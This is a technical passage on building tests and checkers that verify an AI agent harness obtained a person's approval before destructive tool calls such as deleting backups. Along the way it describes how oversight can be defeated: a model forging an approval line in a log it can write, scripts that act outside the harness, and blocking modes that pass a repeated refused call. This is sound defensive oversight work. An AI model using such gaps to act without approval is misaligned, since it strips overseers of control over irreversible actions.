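Counting uses also depends on which permission the harness matches to each call. Shivakumar and colleagues describe a task that may delete A and B once each. The system searches its permissions in order, and the list holds one deletion of B, then one of A. Deleting A and then B works. If the first permission is widened to cover either object, deleting A uses it up. The legitimate deletion of B is then blocked, while a forbidden second deletion of A is allowed under the other permission. To reproduce the harness's decisions, a checker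 therefore needs to know which permission each call used, which is another reason to record it in the derived entry.

### Cards P7 and P8

Joshi's catalogue covers approval requests in card P7 and standing grants in card P8. He tags each clause by the strength of its evidence. "Tested" means that a test or live check in his own harness passed when he recorded the evidence. "Believed" means that he reasoned the claim out, saw it once or tested it only in part. "Open" means that the claim is unresolved or that he found it to be false.

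| Card | Claim | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| P7 | The request shows the harness's own reason before the agent's words | Tested |
| P7 | While the harness runs, it never answers a request automatically | Tested |
| P7 | A stop withdraws every open request, and the harness refuses a later answer | Tested |
| P7 (option) | Each request has an id, and the harness refuses answers with an unknown or used id | Believed |
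| P8 | Saved grants go only into a file that the model can't write, and show what they cover | Tested |
| P8 | A grant to leave the sandbox matches only the byte-identical command | Tested |
| P8 | Every refusal names its source and says that the action did not happen | Tested |

Matching answers by id is the weakest entry, although the refined rule relies on it heavily. Joshi presents it as an option, not an invariant, and his notes call it "a written design". If the harness instead keeps a single slot for the current request, an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw. Suppose requests to delete 17 and 71 are both open, and the "yes" meant for 17 goes to 71. The harness writes allow(c3,71) and starts c3, and the refined rule passes the log. To catch the mistake, the log needs the id of the request that was on the screen, as sent back with the answer. Some frameworks don't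 use ids for this. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list.

P7's clause on stopping fills a gap in the refined rule. Suppose the person presses Stop while the question about c2 is open, and then clicks "approve" in a dialog that is still on the screen. The withdrawal now comes before the approval, so the formula counts the approval as live and lets c2 start. Joshi lists this late click as a corner case and requires the harness to refuse it. A checker can enforce the same thing with one more rule, that an approval counts only if its question is still open:

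`always ( allow(c,h) → previously ( (not withdraw(c) and not answer(c)) since ask(c,h) ) )`

Here "answer" means any earlier yes or no. This rule applies only to individual approvals, because the entries a harness derives from a standing grant aren't responses to a question.

The byte-identical match in P8 applies only to grants to leave the sandbox, the operating-system restrictions on what a command can reach. Joshi lets the developer decide how broadly other saved grants match. His test for the strict match is easy to copy. It saves a grant for an exact command, changes one byte, such as a space or a character in a host name, and confirms that the harness asks for approval again.

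All of these tags describe one private harness, and they come from the author's notes rather than fresh runs. When Joshi scored that harness against his checklist, he marked P7 "not tested" because the mode he used never asks for approval. P8 held, but only in a run where the harness refused to let the model write to its settings, which is not evidence about byte-identical matching. The tags are a reasonable guide to which tests are worth writing, but weak evidence about any other harness.

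### False alarms

Every clause that catches a fault can also fail a run in which nothing went wrong, usually because the log lacks an entry that would explain what happened.

| Clause | Legitimate run that fails | What would prevent the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | One approved decision takes two calls, to delete a backup and its index entry | An approval that lists both calls |
| Same arguments | The person changes 17 to 16 in the dialog, then approves | An approval entry with the corrected arguments |
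| Single use | The deletion fails on a network error and the harness retries it | An approval for a stated number of attempts |
| No withdrawal | The storage service acts on a permission issued before the withdrawal | An entry for that permission, with its expiry |
| Time limit | The approved deletion waits 20 minutes for another job to finish | A longer limit for that tool |
| Authorised person | A manager approves the deletion in a separate ticket system | An entry, written by the harness, that imports the decision |

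Some of these cases come directly from the sources. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that several calls may carry out a single approved decision and need no new approval while they stay within its scope. Kodathala and colleagues treat a person's edits to the arguments as a legitimate part of approval. The withdrawal case comes from Santos-Grueiro's design for systems in which one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. The approval service issues a single-use permission that expires, and it can remain valid until then even if the approval is withdrawn.

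It also matters what counts as the "same arguments." In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, an approval applies to a particular stored value rather than to its text, so if the agent recomputes a summary and gets exactly the same words, the old approval doesn't cover it. An approval tied to a hash of the text would also cover the new summary. The hash seems sufficient for a message that a person has read, but the stricter comparison makes sense if it matters how the agent produced the text.

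A false alarm is less disruptive offline, where someone spends a few minutes reading a log, than at the gate, where it adds a prompt. Joshi notes, from a single observation, that harmless requests push people toward the most permissive mode. The checker should still be no stricter than the gate, because otherwise it will report runs in which the gate worked exactly as its developers intended, and people will learn to ignore it. If the developers want to allow retries, they should put them into the rule for both.

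The retry clause probably needs the most thought, because network errors are common and the right answer depends on the tool. An approval for `delete_backup(17)` could reasonably cover three attempts within 15 minutes, because repeating the call is harmless if the number always refers to the same backup. But if the call is "delete the oldest backup", the first attempt may have succeeded before the connection failed, and a retry would then delete another backup. Each approval should let that call start only once, even if the person has to approve it again.

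## Writing a test that walks the log

A test can check the refined rule in a single pass through the log:

1. Read the entries in order.
2. Translate each entry from the product's own format into one of a few common events.
3. When a tool starts, look up whether the call is destructive.
4. Keep a set of live approvals, meaning those that nobody has used or withdrawn.
5. Stop at the first destructive call that starts without a live approval, and report its position and the missing approval.

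Steps 4 and 5 take about fifteen lines of code. Steps 2 and 3 are harder to get right because they depend on what each product records and what each tool does.

### Translating entries into common events

The rule refers to three kinds of event, and the translator can drop everything else.

| Event | What it must carry |
|---|---|
| allow | call id, arguments, the person who approved |
| withdraw | call id, or `*` if the person stopped the whole run |
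| start | call id, arguments, tool name |

Each event also keeps the position of its original entry, so the test can report where to look in the real log. A denial becomes a "withdraw", which cancels any earlier approval of the same call. In Codex's messages, a client response of `accept` becomes an "allow". In Claude Code's events, an accepting `tool_decision` becomes an "allow" if a person answered a prompt. If the decision came from settings, it has to be handled as a standing grant.

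Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives an exact condition for what a translator may leave out. If two logs look the same after translation, the rule must have the same answer for both. Otherwise no checker that reads only the translated events can always be right. It is easy to break this condition by accident:

- **Dropping the run's id.** If two runs share a log and both contain a call c2, an approval in one run will cover a deletion in the other. The translator can prevent this by putting the run's id into the call id.
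- **Using "finished" when the log has no start entry.** The faulty twin then passes, because its approval at event 8 comes before the finish at event 9. Using the request instead would fail every properly approved call.
- **Copying the arguments from the request into the start.** The swap from backup 17 to backup 71 disappears.
- **Splitting a combined "approved and started" entry into two events.** The translator then invents an order that the harness never recorded, and the call always passes.

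*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) gives another reason not to split entries. If one call makes several facts true at once and the translator spreads them over several steps, any time limit the checker counts in steps will be wrong. Ferrando describes the opposite mistake, where dropping entries makes an old approval look recent. A rule that measures time by the clock avoids both problems.

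If a log lacks something the rule needs, the translator should raise an error instead of guessing.

### The checker

```python
LABELS = {"list_backups": "safe", "delete_backup": "destructive"}
APPROVERS = {"dana"}

def check(events):
    live = set()              # approvals that nobody has used or withdrawn
    for e in events:
        if e["kind"] == "allow" and e["who"] in APPROVERS:
            live.add((e["call"], e["args"]))
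        elif e["kind"] == "withdraw":             # "*" means the whole run
            live = {a for a in live if e["call"] not in ("*", a[0])}
        elif e["kind"] == "start":
            label = LABELS.get(e["tool"])
            if label is None:
                return e["pos"], f"{e['tool']} has no label"
            needed = (e["call"], e["args"])
            if label == "destructive" and needed not in live:
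                return e["pos"], f"no live approval for {needed}"
            live.discard(needed)
    return None

def test_deletions_were_approved():
    with open("run.jsonl") as log:
        assert check(translate(log)) is None
```

Each product needs its own `translate` function. It should turn the arguments into text with the keys in a fixed order, so that two copies of the same arguments always match. The checker reads the arguments with `e["args"]`, which crashes if they are missing. `e.get("args")` would instead return `None`, so an approval and a start that both lacked arguments would match.

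The table traces the set `live` on the two example logs. Events 1 to 6 are the same in both and leave the set empty. Event 3 is the start of c1, which needs no approval because `list_backups` is labeled "safe".

| Event | Correct run | Live afterwards | Faulty twin | Live afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | approval requested for c2 | none | approval requested for c2 | none |
| 7 | allow(c2,17) | (c2,17) | **start(c2,17)** | the check stops |
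| 8 | start(c2,17) | none | not read | |
| 9–10 | c2 finished, run ended | none | not read | |

For the correct run, `check` returns `None` and the test passes. For the faulty twin, it returns position 7 and the message "no live approval for ('c2', '17')".

The checker reads each entry once, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the log, except that for each withdrawal it also scans the live approvals. Memory use grows only with the number of approvals live at the same time, provided `translate` passes on events one by one instead of loading the whole file. An approved call that never starts stays in the set until the run ends.

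The code leaves out the time limit and doesn't reject a click that arrives after a stop. Rejecting such clicks would require a second set to hold the questions that are still open.

A gate can use the same loop, but when a call violates the rule, the gate should refuse it, leave `live` as it is and continue. Ferrando points out that a monitor that stays in a "violated" state after one rejected request will also block later valid requests. Clearing its memory after each rejection would erase approvals and withdrawals that still matter.

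### Labelling the calls

The quickest way to label tools is by keywords in their names. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* labels a tool destructive if its name contains one of ten keywords, including "delete", "remove", "clear" and "drop", unless the name begins with `get_`, `list_` or a similar reading word. The table applies those keywords to four invented calls.

| Call | Keywords alone | Keywords with the exemption | Correct label |
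|---|---|---|---|
| `bash("rm backups/17.tar")` | safe | safe | destructive |
| `clear_search_filter()` | destructive | destructive | safe |
| `list_deleted_backups()` | destructive | safe | safe |
| `get_and_clear_queue()` | destructive | safe | destructive |

The first row shows the more serious error, because the checker ignores a real deletion and the test passes. The error in the second row causes a false alarm, which somebody will notice. With the exemption, the checker handles the third call correctly but gets the fourth wrong.

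The paper added the exemption after keyword matching had labelled some read-only tools in its own data as financial actions. It also used keywords to recognise approvals, and one of them, "ack", matched unrelated tools in a Slack test suite, presumably because "slack" ends in those letters. A false approval match is worse than a wrong label on one tool because it can make every later deletion in the run look approved.

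Even a correct match can mislead. In the paper's worked example, an agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The translation keeps the last two as "approval" and "destructive", so the run passes. But the model requested the `confirm_for_deletion` call, and the tool's name doesn't show whether any person answered.

It's better to have a person label a tool that does one thing, as in `LABELS`. A shell tool can do almost anything, so its label has to depend on the command. Invariant Labs' *Reference for Rule Writing* has an example that runs Semgrep, a program that searches code for known patterns, on each shell command. A list of dangerous patterns will always have gaps, though. `mv new.tar backups/17.tar` contains neither "rm" nor "delete", but it overwrites the backup. It is safer to list the commands that only read and to label every other command destructive.

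If the gate and the checker share one set of labels, and it lists `drop_table` as a read, both will make the same mistake. Separate lists are less convenient, but a developer can compare them before running any tests, and every disagreement is either a hole in the gate or an error in the checker.

A tool without a label should fail the test. If the checker treated it as safe, a developer could add a tool called `purge_all` and the tests would still pass. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a tool that matches no keyword produces no event, so the checker can't flag attacks that end with such a tool, for example by editing a calendar or a spam rule. Treating unknown tools as destructive would be safe, but the test would report a missing approval, and the developer would look for the problem in the gate. If the test instead reports "`purge_all` has no label", the developer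 can quickly add one.

### Why not compare the run with an expected sequence?

Many test tools compare the calls in a run with a list the developer wrote in advance. AgentV's *Tool Trajectory Evaluators* documents three modes. "Exact" allows no missing or extra calls, "in order" allows other calls in between, and "any order" only requires each tool to be called a minimum number of times. These modes check tool calls, so the person's approval has to appear as a tool call. For example, the expected list could be `list_backups`, `ask_person`, `delete_backup`.

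| What the agent did | Exact | In order | Any order | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list, ask about 17 (yes), delete 17 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| list, list again, ask about 17 (yes), delete 17 | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| list, delete 71, ask about 17 (yes), delete 17 | fail | **pass** | **pass** | fail |
| list, ask about 17 (no), stop | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** | pass |
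| list, ask about 17 (no), delete 17 | **pass** | **pass** | **pass** | fail |

Bold marks the results that differ from the refined rule. In the second row, the agent looked at the list twice, which is harmless, but exact matching rejects the run. In the third, the agent deleted backup 71 without asking anyone, and in-order matching accepts the run because it ignores extra calls between the expected ones.

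AgentV recommends exact matching for security-critical workflows. Exact matching would catch the deletion of 71, but it would miss the last row, where the person said no and the agent deleted the backup anyway, because the names of the calls and their order match what the developer expected. AgentV can also compare a call's arguments and duration, but its documentation doesn't describe a way to compare results, and the person's "no" is recorded as a result.

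Expected sequences also need more upkeep. A developer has to write one for each task, while the approval rule applies to every task unchanged. Red Hat's guide to testing agents, which compares the set of tools called with an expected set, advises reviewing the expectations whenever someone adds a tool, changes a prompt or switches models. It also suggests running each query eight times and accepting, for example, an 85% success rate. That is reasonable for testing whether the agent picks the right search tool, but an approval test should fail if even one of the eight runs deletes something without approval.

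Expected sequences are still right when the task requires certain steps, because an ordering rule of this kind never requires the agent to do anything.

### What existing libraries offer

Two tools from Invariant Labs, an AI security company, look suitable. With the library in *Invariant testing*, a developer writes tests in pytest, the usual Python test framework, and a failed assertion points to the exact part of the log that caused it. According to *Traces*, a test can select all calls to a given tool, and each result includes its position, such as `1.tool_calls.0`. A developer could compare these positions to check order.

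Invariant Labs' rule language describes forbidden patterns. `(output: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)` matches a tool result followed at any distance by a call, while `~>` matches only direct neighbours. *Invariant Guardrails* shows that the rules can run on a developer's own machine over a recorded list of messages. But every example in the rule reference matches events in the log, whereas the approval rule concerns a missing approval.

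Both tools have a more basic problem with this rule, because the data model in Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* has messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but no entries for approvals or the start of execution. The example's correct and faulty runs would look identical in that format unless the developer added both kinds of event.

Neither tool seems to get much maintenance. Snyk (2025), a software security company, announced in June 2025 that it had acquired Invariant Labs. A November 2025 copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub page lists the testing library as last updated on 5 June 2025 and the rule engine on 28 July 2025. As of June 2026, SourcePulse's open-source tracking page, *invariant by invariantlabs-ai*, listed the rule engine's last change as three months earlier and its responsiveness as "Inactive". The GitHub copy and the SourcePulse page are both second-hand sources, so anyone planning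 to rely on these tools should check the repositories first.

Trajex has the closest ready-made assertion, `never_before("delete_account", "verify_permissions")`, which follows the precedence pattern. It fails if the agent deletes an account before checking permissions or without ever checking them, and passes if the agent deletes no account. But it compares only the tools' names, so one permission check at the start would satisfy it for every account the agent deletes afterwards. A developer can list an agent's destructive tools in a file for Trajex's automatic scan, but the documentation doesn't mention any failure for tools missing from the list.

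Trajex can also learn the usual order from earlier runs. In its sample output, `confirm_user` came before `delete_account` in 94% of them. For an approval rule, someone would need to check the other 6% before using the set as a baseline. Version 0.3.0 was still the latest release in October 2026, and the sample output is dated April, so that release could be about six months old.

### When a formula is better than code

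General monitors take a formula and a log and walk the log themselves. One is MonPoly, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes as maintained and reports running unmodified in 2026. The user supplies a timestamped log, a formula for the violation, and a file that declares the events. For a violation of the simple approval rule, the formula is `start(c) AND NOT (ONCE allow(c))`, and MonPoly reports every position where it is true. MonPoly doesn't accept every formula, but `monpoly -check` shows whether it can monitor a given one.

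The paper argues that hand-written checks are hard to audit and reuse because each application has its own version with its own bookkeeping, though it acknowledges that ordinary code could do the same job as formulas. Formulas are most useful for rules that combine data with time, such as "no more than two actions on one device within six hours", where hand-written code easily goes wrong at the edge of the window. They also make sense when a team has dozens of rules, or when the people who must approve the rules don't read Python. If mistakes would be serious enough to justify it, a team can use VeriMon, a version of MonPoly whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof.

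A formula replaces only the code that walks the log, though. In the paper, translating and labeling the logs still required custom scripts, and both of the matching errors it reports were in those scripts. For a single approval rule, the short Python function is probably the better choice, because any developer can read it and the error message can name the missing approval.

The choice of logic also limits what a rule can express. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic temporal logic about the past can't compute a rate, such as the share of false alarms over a rolling window. Computing a rate requires a logic with counting, which MonPoly supports.

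*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a research system that uses logic designed for agents. Before each call, the system checks whether the call would complete a bad prefix, after which no continuation of the run could obey the rules. Its formulas can refer to the results of earlier calls, so a rule could require that the answer to `ask_person` was "yes".

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of rules both to score finished runs and to block calls, and leave the rules that an unfinished run can't break to the offline check. Two of their design choices don't suit approvals:

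- The score is the weighted share of rules that the run obeyed. With twenty equal rules, a run that deletes a database without permission but obeys the other nineteen scores 0.95.
- In one of the blocking modes, a refused call goes through if the model repeats it unchanged.

### Testing the checker

The checker needs its own tests, because one that always returned `None` would pass every log. The simplest tests use hand-made logs of one to three events, and each log breaks exactly one clause.

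| Clause | Log | Must fail at | Passes wrongly if the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval comes first | start(c2,17), allow(c2,17) | 1 | looks for an approval anywhere in the log |
| Same call | allow(c2,17), start(c4,17) | 2 | compares only the arguments |
| Same arguments | allow(c2,17), start(c2,71) | 2 | compares only the call ids |
| Single use | allow(c2,17), start(c2,17), start(c2,17) | 3 | lacks the `discard` line |
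| No withdrawal | allow(c2,17), withdraw(*), start(c2,17) | 3 | ignores "withdraw" |
| Authorised person | allow(c2,17) by the model, start(c2,17) | 2 | ignores `who` |
| Known tool | start of `purge_all` | 1 | treats unknown tools as safe |

The tests should compare the position as well as the verdict, because a checker can reject an invalid log for the wrong reason. They should also include a few valid logs, because a checker that rejected everything would otherwise pass every test. Good choices are valid logs that almost break the rule, such as one where someone approves a call, withdraws the approval and approves the call again before it starts, or one where someone withdraws approval for c3 between the approval and the start of c2.

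Hand-made logs cover only the combinations that somebody thought of. To test others, a developer can write a second, slower checker straight from the definition. For every destructive start, it searches the earlier events for a matching approval with no matching withdrawal or start after it. A script then generates random logs and compares the two checkers' results. The script should choose from only two or three call ids and arguments. With thousands, approvals would hardly ever match a start, and nearly every log would fail at its first destructive start without testing anything else.

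With so few values, a test can even try every short log. Two calls and two arguments give four possible approvals and four possible starts. There are also three possible withdrawals, one for each call and one for the whole run. These eleven events form 177,155 logs of one to five events, which a laptop can check in seconds. Random logs are then needed only for longer runs.

Other tests of `check` don't need a second checker. If `check` reports a violation at some position, the log cut off just before that position must pass, and adding any entries to the end of the full log must not change the result. Both requirements follow because the rule is a safety property.

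An existing monitor can also serve as the second checker. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly on the same events as their own code, and the two agreed at every time point. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found full agreement among its own checker, MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu. But all four read the same translated log, so their agreement is not evidence that the translation was right.

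Testing the translation requires a real log in the product's own format. A developer can take a recorded run that passes, move the approval entry to just after the start of the deletion, and run everything from `translate` onwards. The test must now fail at the start of the deletion. If it still passes, the translator has probably treated another entry as the approval, or the end of the deletion call as its start.

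## Whether the log shows what happened, and in what order

A checker reads log entries, which can be in a different order from the actions they record. Suppose the faulty harness starts deleting backup 17 at 0 seconds, the person clicks "approve" at 2 seconds, and the deletion ends at 5 seconds. The table shows two ways to log this run.

| Time | What happens | One entry per call, at the end | Separate start and finish entries |
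|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the deletion starts | | c2 started |
| 2 s | the person approves | approval granted for c2 | approval granted for c2 |
| 5 s | the deletion ends | c2 `delete_backup(17)` ran | c2 finished |

If the log has one entry per call, the approval appears before the deletion, so the test passes even though the harness never waited for the approval. The test correctly fails at "c2 started" if the log has separate entries for each call's start and end.

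A translator could subtract the call's duration from the 5 seconds, as with Claude Code's `tool_result` events, but this works only if the duration covers just the execution. Suppose a harness receives the request at 0 seconds and the approval at 2, then runs the deletion until 5. If it times the call from the request, the duration is also 5 seconds. The subtraction then puts the start of the deletion at 0, before the approval, and the test fails a correct run.

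### Logging the start before acting

A pass means that the approval entry comes before the start entry. The tester wants to conclude that the approval itself came before the deletion, which follows if the harness obeys two rules:

1. It writes the approval entry after the person approves.
2. It writes the start entry before the tool starts.

A pass then shows that the person approved the action, the harness logged the approval, the harness logged the start of the tool, and the tool started, in that order. A harness that logs actions only when they finish breaks rule 2, so its entries can be in the right order even when the actions were not.

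Even with these rules, a test can fail a run that happened in the right order. Suppose the person approves at 2.0 seconds, the harness starts the tool at 2.1, and a background thread writes the approval entry at 2.3. The start entry comes first in the log, so the test fails the run even though the harness waited for approval. To prevent this, the harness should write the approval entry before it starts the tool.

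If the harness logs an action before running it, the start entry can describe something that never took effect. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 sessions of coding agents and found that 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded. Their system marks a change as "proposed" when it starts, and later as acknowledged, rejected or timed out. An approval test should use the start entry even if the attempt failed, because the harness should have waited for approval either way. A test of which files changed needs the completion entry.

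If a crash occurs between the start and finish entries, the log can't show whether backup 17 still exists. On restart, the harness should close the call with an entry such as "outcome unknown", and the tester has to check the disk.

### Parallel calls, clocks and reused call ids

Suppose a rule requires the agent to finish verifying a new backup before it deletes an old one. The harness starts both calls at the same moment. The verification takes 60 seconds and the deletion takes 90. If the harness logs only results, the verification appears first in the log, whether the results are listed in the order they finished or the order the model made the calls. The test passes, even though the deletion had already been running for a minute when the verification finished. Separate start and finish entries with call IDs would show the overlap.

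Sorting entries by timestamp introduces other errors. Two entries can have the same millisecond, and then their order depends on the sorting program. Joshi reports a test that counted requests as coming after a Stop when they arrived in the same millisecond, and he advises counting by sequence number instead. The part of the harness that writes the log should give each entry a number one higher than the last. If approvals and tool calls go into separate files, a checker can put them in order only if the files share one series of numbers. *AI Harness Engineering* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026) lists a permission record and a tool trace as separate outputs of a harness.

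Clocks on different machines can disagree by seconds. If the approval service's clock is 3 seconds slow, it stamps an approval given at 14:00:05 as 14:00:02, so the approval appears to come before a deletion that started at 14:00:04. If each clock is within one second of the true time, two timestamps establish an order only when they are more than 2 seconds apart. For closer pairs, a test that has only timestamps should report "undecided".

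Call ids can also repeat. Joshi notes that when a harness discards a reply and asks the model again, the new reply may reuse the old ids, and that weak models sometimes send blank or duplicate ids. Suppose the harness asks a person to approve call c2 while the reply is still arriving, the person approves, and the connection then drops. If the harness retries and the new reply also has a c2 with the same arguments, the checker matches it with the earlier approval. The log should carry an attempt number, or an id that the harness creates and never reuses, so that the test can determine whether the approval was for the call that ran.

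Some harnesses save time by starting read-only calls before the model has finished its reply. If the harness logs requests only when the reply is complete, a call can start before its request appears in the log, and a harmless run will fail a rule that every start needs an earlier request. It is better to log each request as soon as its arguments are complete, and to log the end of the reply separately. The test can then check that no destructive call starts before the reply containing it has ended. This check matters because a broken connection can cut a command short, and `rm -r backups/old` without its last three characters deletes the whole backups folder.

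### Lamport's "happened before"

Sequence numbers show the order of entries when one program writes the whole log. They are less useful when an agent starts a *helper*, a second agent with its own log, because entry 12 in the helper's log may be earlier or later than entry 40 in the parent's.

Lamport dealt with this problem in 1978, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. He defined a relation, "happened before", that doesn't depend on clocks:

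- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- Sending a message happened before receiving it.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, which means no chain of messages could have carried information from one to the other. They may occur at different times.

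Suppose a helper requests c2 and sends the question to the parent, which asks the person and records the approval. The helper's log contains "requested" and "started", and the parent's contains "asked" and "approved". The message from helper to parent means that "requested" happened before "asked", but nothing recorded connects "approved" with "started". Three orders fit the two logs:

1. requested, started, asked, approved
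2. requested, asked, started, approved
3. requested, asked, approved, started

Only the last one obeys the approval rule. A merged log would show just one of the three, so the verdict would depend on the program that merged the logs.

The rule should therefore require that the approval *happened before* the start, in Lamport's sense. If the helper waits for the answer and logs its arrival before starting c2, only the third order remains possible. This version also fails a run in which the person clicked "approve" a second before the start but the helper hadn't yet received the answer. It should fail, because the helper didn't wait, and with a slower person the same code would have deleted the backup before the click.

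The simplest way to link a tool's start entry to its approval is to put the approval event's id in the start entry. But a badly written harness could commit to running the tool without checking for approval, then look up the id only to fill in the log. A random token that the approval code creates when the approver clicks is stronger evidence, because the code that starts the tool can't have it any earlier. If the start entry contains the token, and the harness wrote that entry before running the tool, the approval came first, regardless of the timestamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends that approvals in production carry a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action. When one agent delegates to another, the paper's format also records the requesting agent's identity, the scope of its authority and a hash of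 the parent event in that agent's log.

Withdrawals need a different test. If the person presses Stop in the parent's window and the helper starts c2 before the Stop message reaches it, the two events are concurrent, and the helper couldn't have known about the Stop. The test should fail only if the Stop happened before the start. A stricter harness can make the helper ask the parent for permission immediately before every destructive call. The parent's log then contains both the Stop and the permission, in a definite order.

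Lamport's paper also describes numbered clocks. Each process keeps a counter and attaches it to its messages, and a receiver raises its own counter above any number it receives. An approval that happened before the start has a lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that it happened before. An approval numbered 12 and a start numbered 15 may be concurrent. *Vector clocks*, which keep a counter for every process, distinguish these cases. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a single counter, plus an optional tag that marks calls as concurrent. Khan and Kumar K S propose hybrid clocks that combine ordinary time with a counter, but they don't measure how well these clocks work. For one approval rule, a link from the start to its approval is probably easier to build than any of these clocks.

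The link can also get lost in places other than helpers. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) lists delegation and merging parallel work among eight things an agent system must get right to preserve an authorisation.

### Actions that never reach the log

A harness can record only the actions that go through it. If the model runs `python cleanup.py`, the log contains one start even if the script deletes forty files. A script may also schedule a deletion for the next morning, after the run has ended.

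Entries can also be wrong about when a command stopped. In one mode of Joshi's harness, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately gave the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials. A test that checks for changes after a stop would have passed those logs.

Part of a log may also be missing. Khan and Kumar K S calculated that a tool limited to 2 MiB of history would lose 48.1% of the data in their transcripts. If the lost part contains an approval, a properly approved deletion fails the test, and any deletion in the lost part goes unchecked. Sequence numbers that start at 1 reveal entries missing from the beginning or the middle, and a final "run ended" entry shows that the log wasn't cut off at the end. Neither reveals an action that the harness never recorded.

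*Agent Flight Recorder* protects entries with a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so later changes break the chain. In tests on simulated agent workloads, it detected all edited, deleted and reordered entries without false alarms, and added about 48 microseconds per event. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness. A hash chain preserves whatever order the harness wrote, so the misleading log from the opening example would pass every integrity check.

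Their format would need a small addition for testing approval rules. One record holds a call's approval, execution and effects, so the recorder can't complete it until the effects are known. The format includes the time of the approval but lists no separate time for the start of execution, and a tester would need both to check which came first.

The best check on completeness is a record that the harness doesn't write. If the backup service keeps its own log, a tester can match the deletions in it with the deletion starts in the event log. If the service logged three deletions and the event log shows only two starts, one deletion bypassed the harness. This is less likely if only the harness is given the deletion password and the model's shell commands can't read it.

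### Who may write an approval event

A model with shell access could add a line like this to a log file that it can write to:

`{"kind": "allow", "call": "c2", "args": "17", "who": "dana"}`

The checker would accept it because Dana is authorised. The log therefore has to be somewhere no tool can write, and only the code that handles the person's answer should be able to create approval events.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for giving agents access to tools, has separate fields for the user the agent acts for and the operator who approved the action. A test can require these to be different people if the organisation doesn't let anyone approve their own agent's deletions. It can also check a signature, as long as the agent can't get at the signing key. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, no such system can guarantee that new entries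 are true, although earlier entries remain protected.

### What tracing standards record about approvals

The OpenTelemetry project publishes common formats for monitoring data, including a set of names for generative AI. Its *Gen AI* lists attributes for a tool call's id, arguments and result, but none for an approval or an approver. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names operations such as `execute_tool` and `invoke_agent`, but none for asking a person.

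The *Gen AI* page marks all these attributes as moved. OpenTelemetry now keeps its generative AI conventions in a separate repository, which *NovaFabric* (2026) describes as a living specification with no tagged releases as of August 2026. Developers should check that repository before concluding that approvals are still missing, and should note the date of the version they use.

A harness can add its own events in the meantime, as Claude Code does with `tool_decision`, but then each product uses its own names. A trace may also lack approval entries only because the harness never exported them. The checker shouldn't report a missing approval unless the harness is known to record approvals.

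OpenTelemetry records timed intervals called *spans*. A span has a start time and can reference a parent span, so it could show the early start in the opening example. But OpenTelemetry's software normally exports a span only after it ends, so if the harness crashes during the deletion, the span may never arrive. A trace therefore can't replace a log that the harness writes before it acts.

Other formats differ just as much. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) applied one analysis tool to sample traces from six vendors' formats and got completeness scores from 42.9% to 85.7%. He used one illustrative example per format and was the only annotator, so the scores shouldn't be read as a ranking of the products. He reports that Claude's tool-use format puts calls and results inside the message history, with no entry for the start of execution, while OpenAI's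 Agents SDK has separate span types for functions, safety checks and handoffs between agents.

Privacy settings can remove fields that a checker needs. OpenTelemetry warns that tool arguments may contain sensitive information, and Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. Their log omits command text by default, so a checker can't tell whether a shell command was destructive or whether its arguments changed after approval. The harness can avoid this by labeling the command as destructive or not and hashing its arguments before it drops the text. The hash should include a secret key, because otherwise anyone could recover a short argument such as "17" by trying every number.

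### Cards S1, T2 and T3

Three cards in Joshi's catalogue describe how his harness handles crashes, parallel calls and discarded replies.

| Card | Claim | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The log contains a call with side effects before its tool starts | Tested |
| S1 | After a forced kill, every call has one result or a stand-in, or the chat refuses to continue | Tested |
| S1 | A call that never started says "not run" | Open |
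| T2 | Every call has exactly one result, matched by id and stored in call order | Tested |
| T3 | Only read-only calls start before the reply ends | Tested |
| T3 | The harness never shows or stores a cut reply as complete | Open |

The open claim in S1 is about calls that a crash stopped before they started. Joshi's harness labels these calls "outcome unknown, check before repeating", the same label it gives calls that may have run. S1 requires the call to be in the log before the tool starts, but a request entry would satisfy that. A separate start entry would show that some of these calls never ran, because a call that never ran would not have one.

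This assumes that the entries survive. Joshi counts an entry as written once the operating system has it, which protects it if the harness crashes but not if the power fails. If the backup is on another company's server, a power cut could erase the start entry while the deletion goes ahead. Forcing every entry onto the disk is slower, but a harness could force only the entries for destructive calls, which are usually rare.

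S1 also requires a single writer for each log, because two harness processes could otherwise give different entries the same sequence number. Joshi's harness uses a lock file to prevent a second process from starting on the same log. His test for S1 kills the harness before, during and after a tool runs, then restarts it and checks the log.

Under T2, results appear in the order the model made the calls, which keeps repeated runs comparable in a way that completion order would not. A result's position therefore doesn't show which call finished first, so a rule about that still needs sequence numbers. Joshi's test for T2 runs two calls in parallel, makes the second finish first, and checks that each result goes to the right call.

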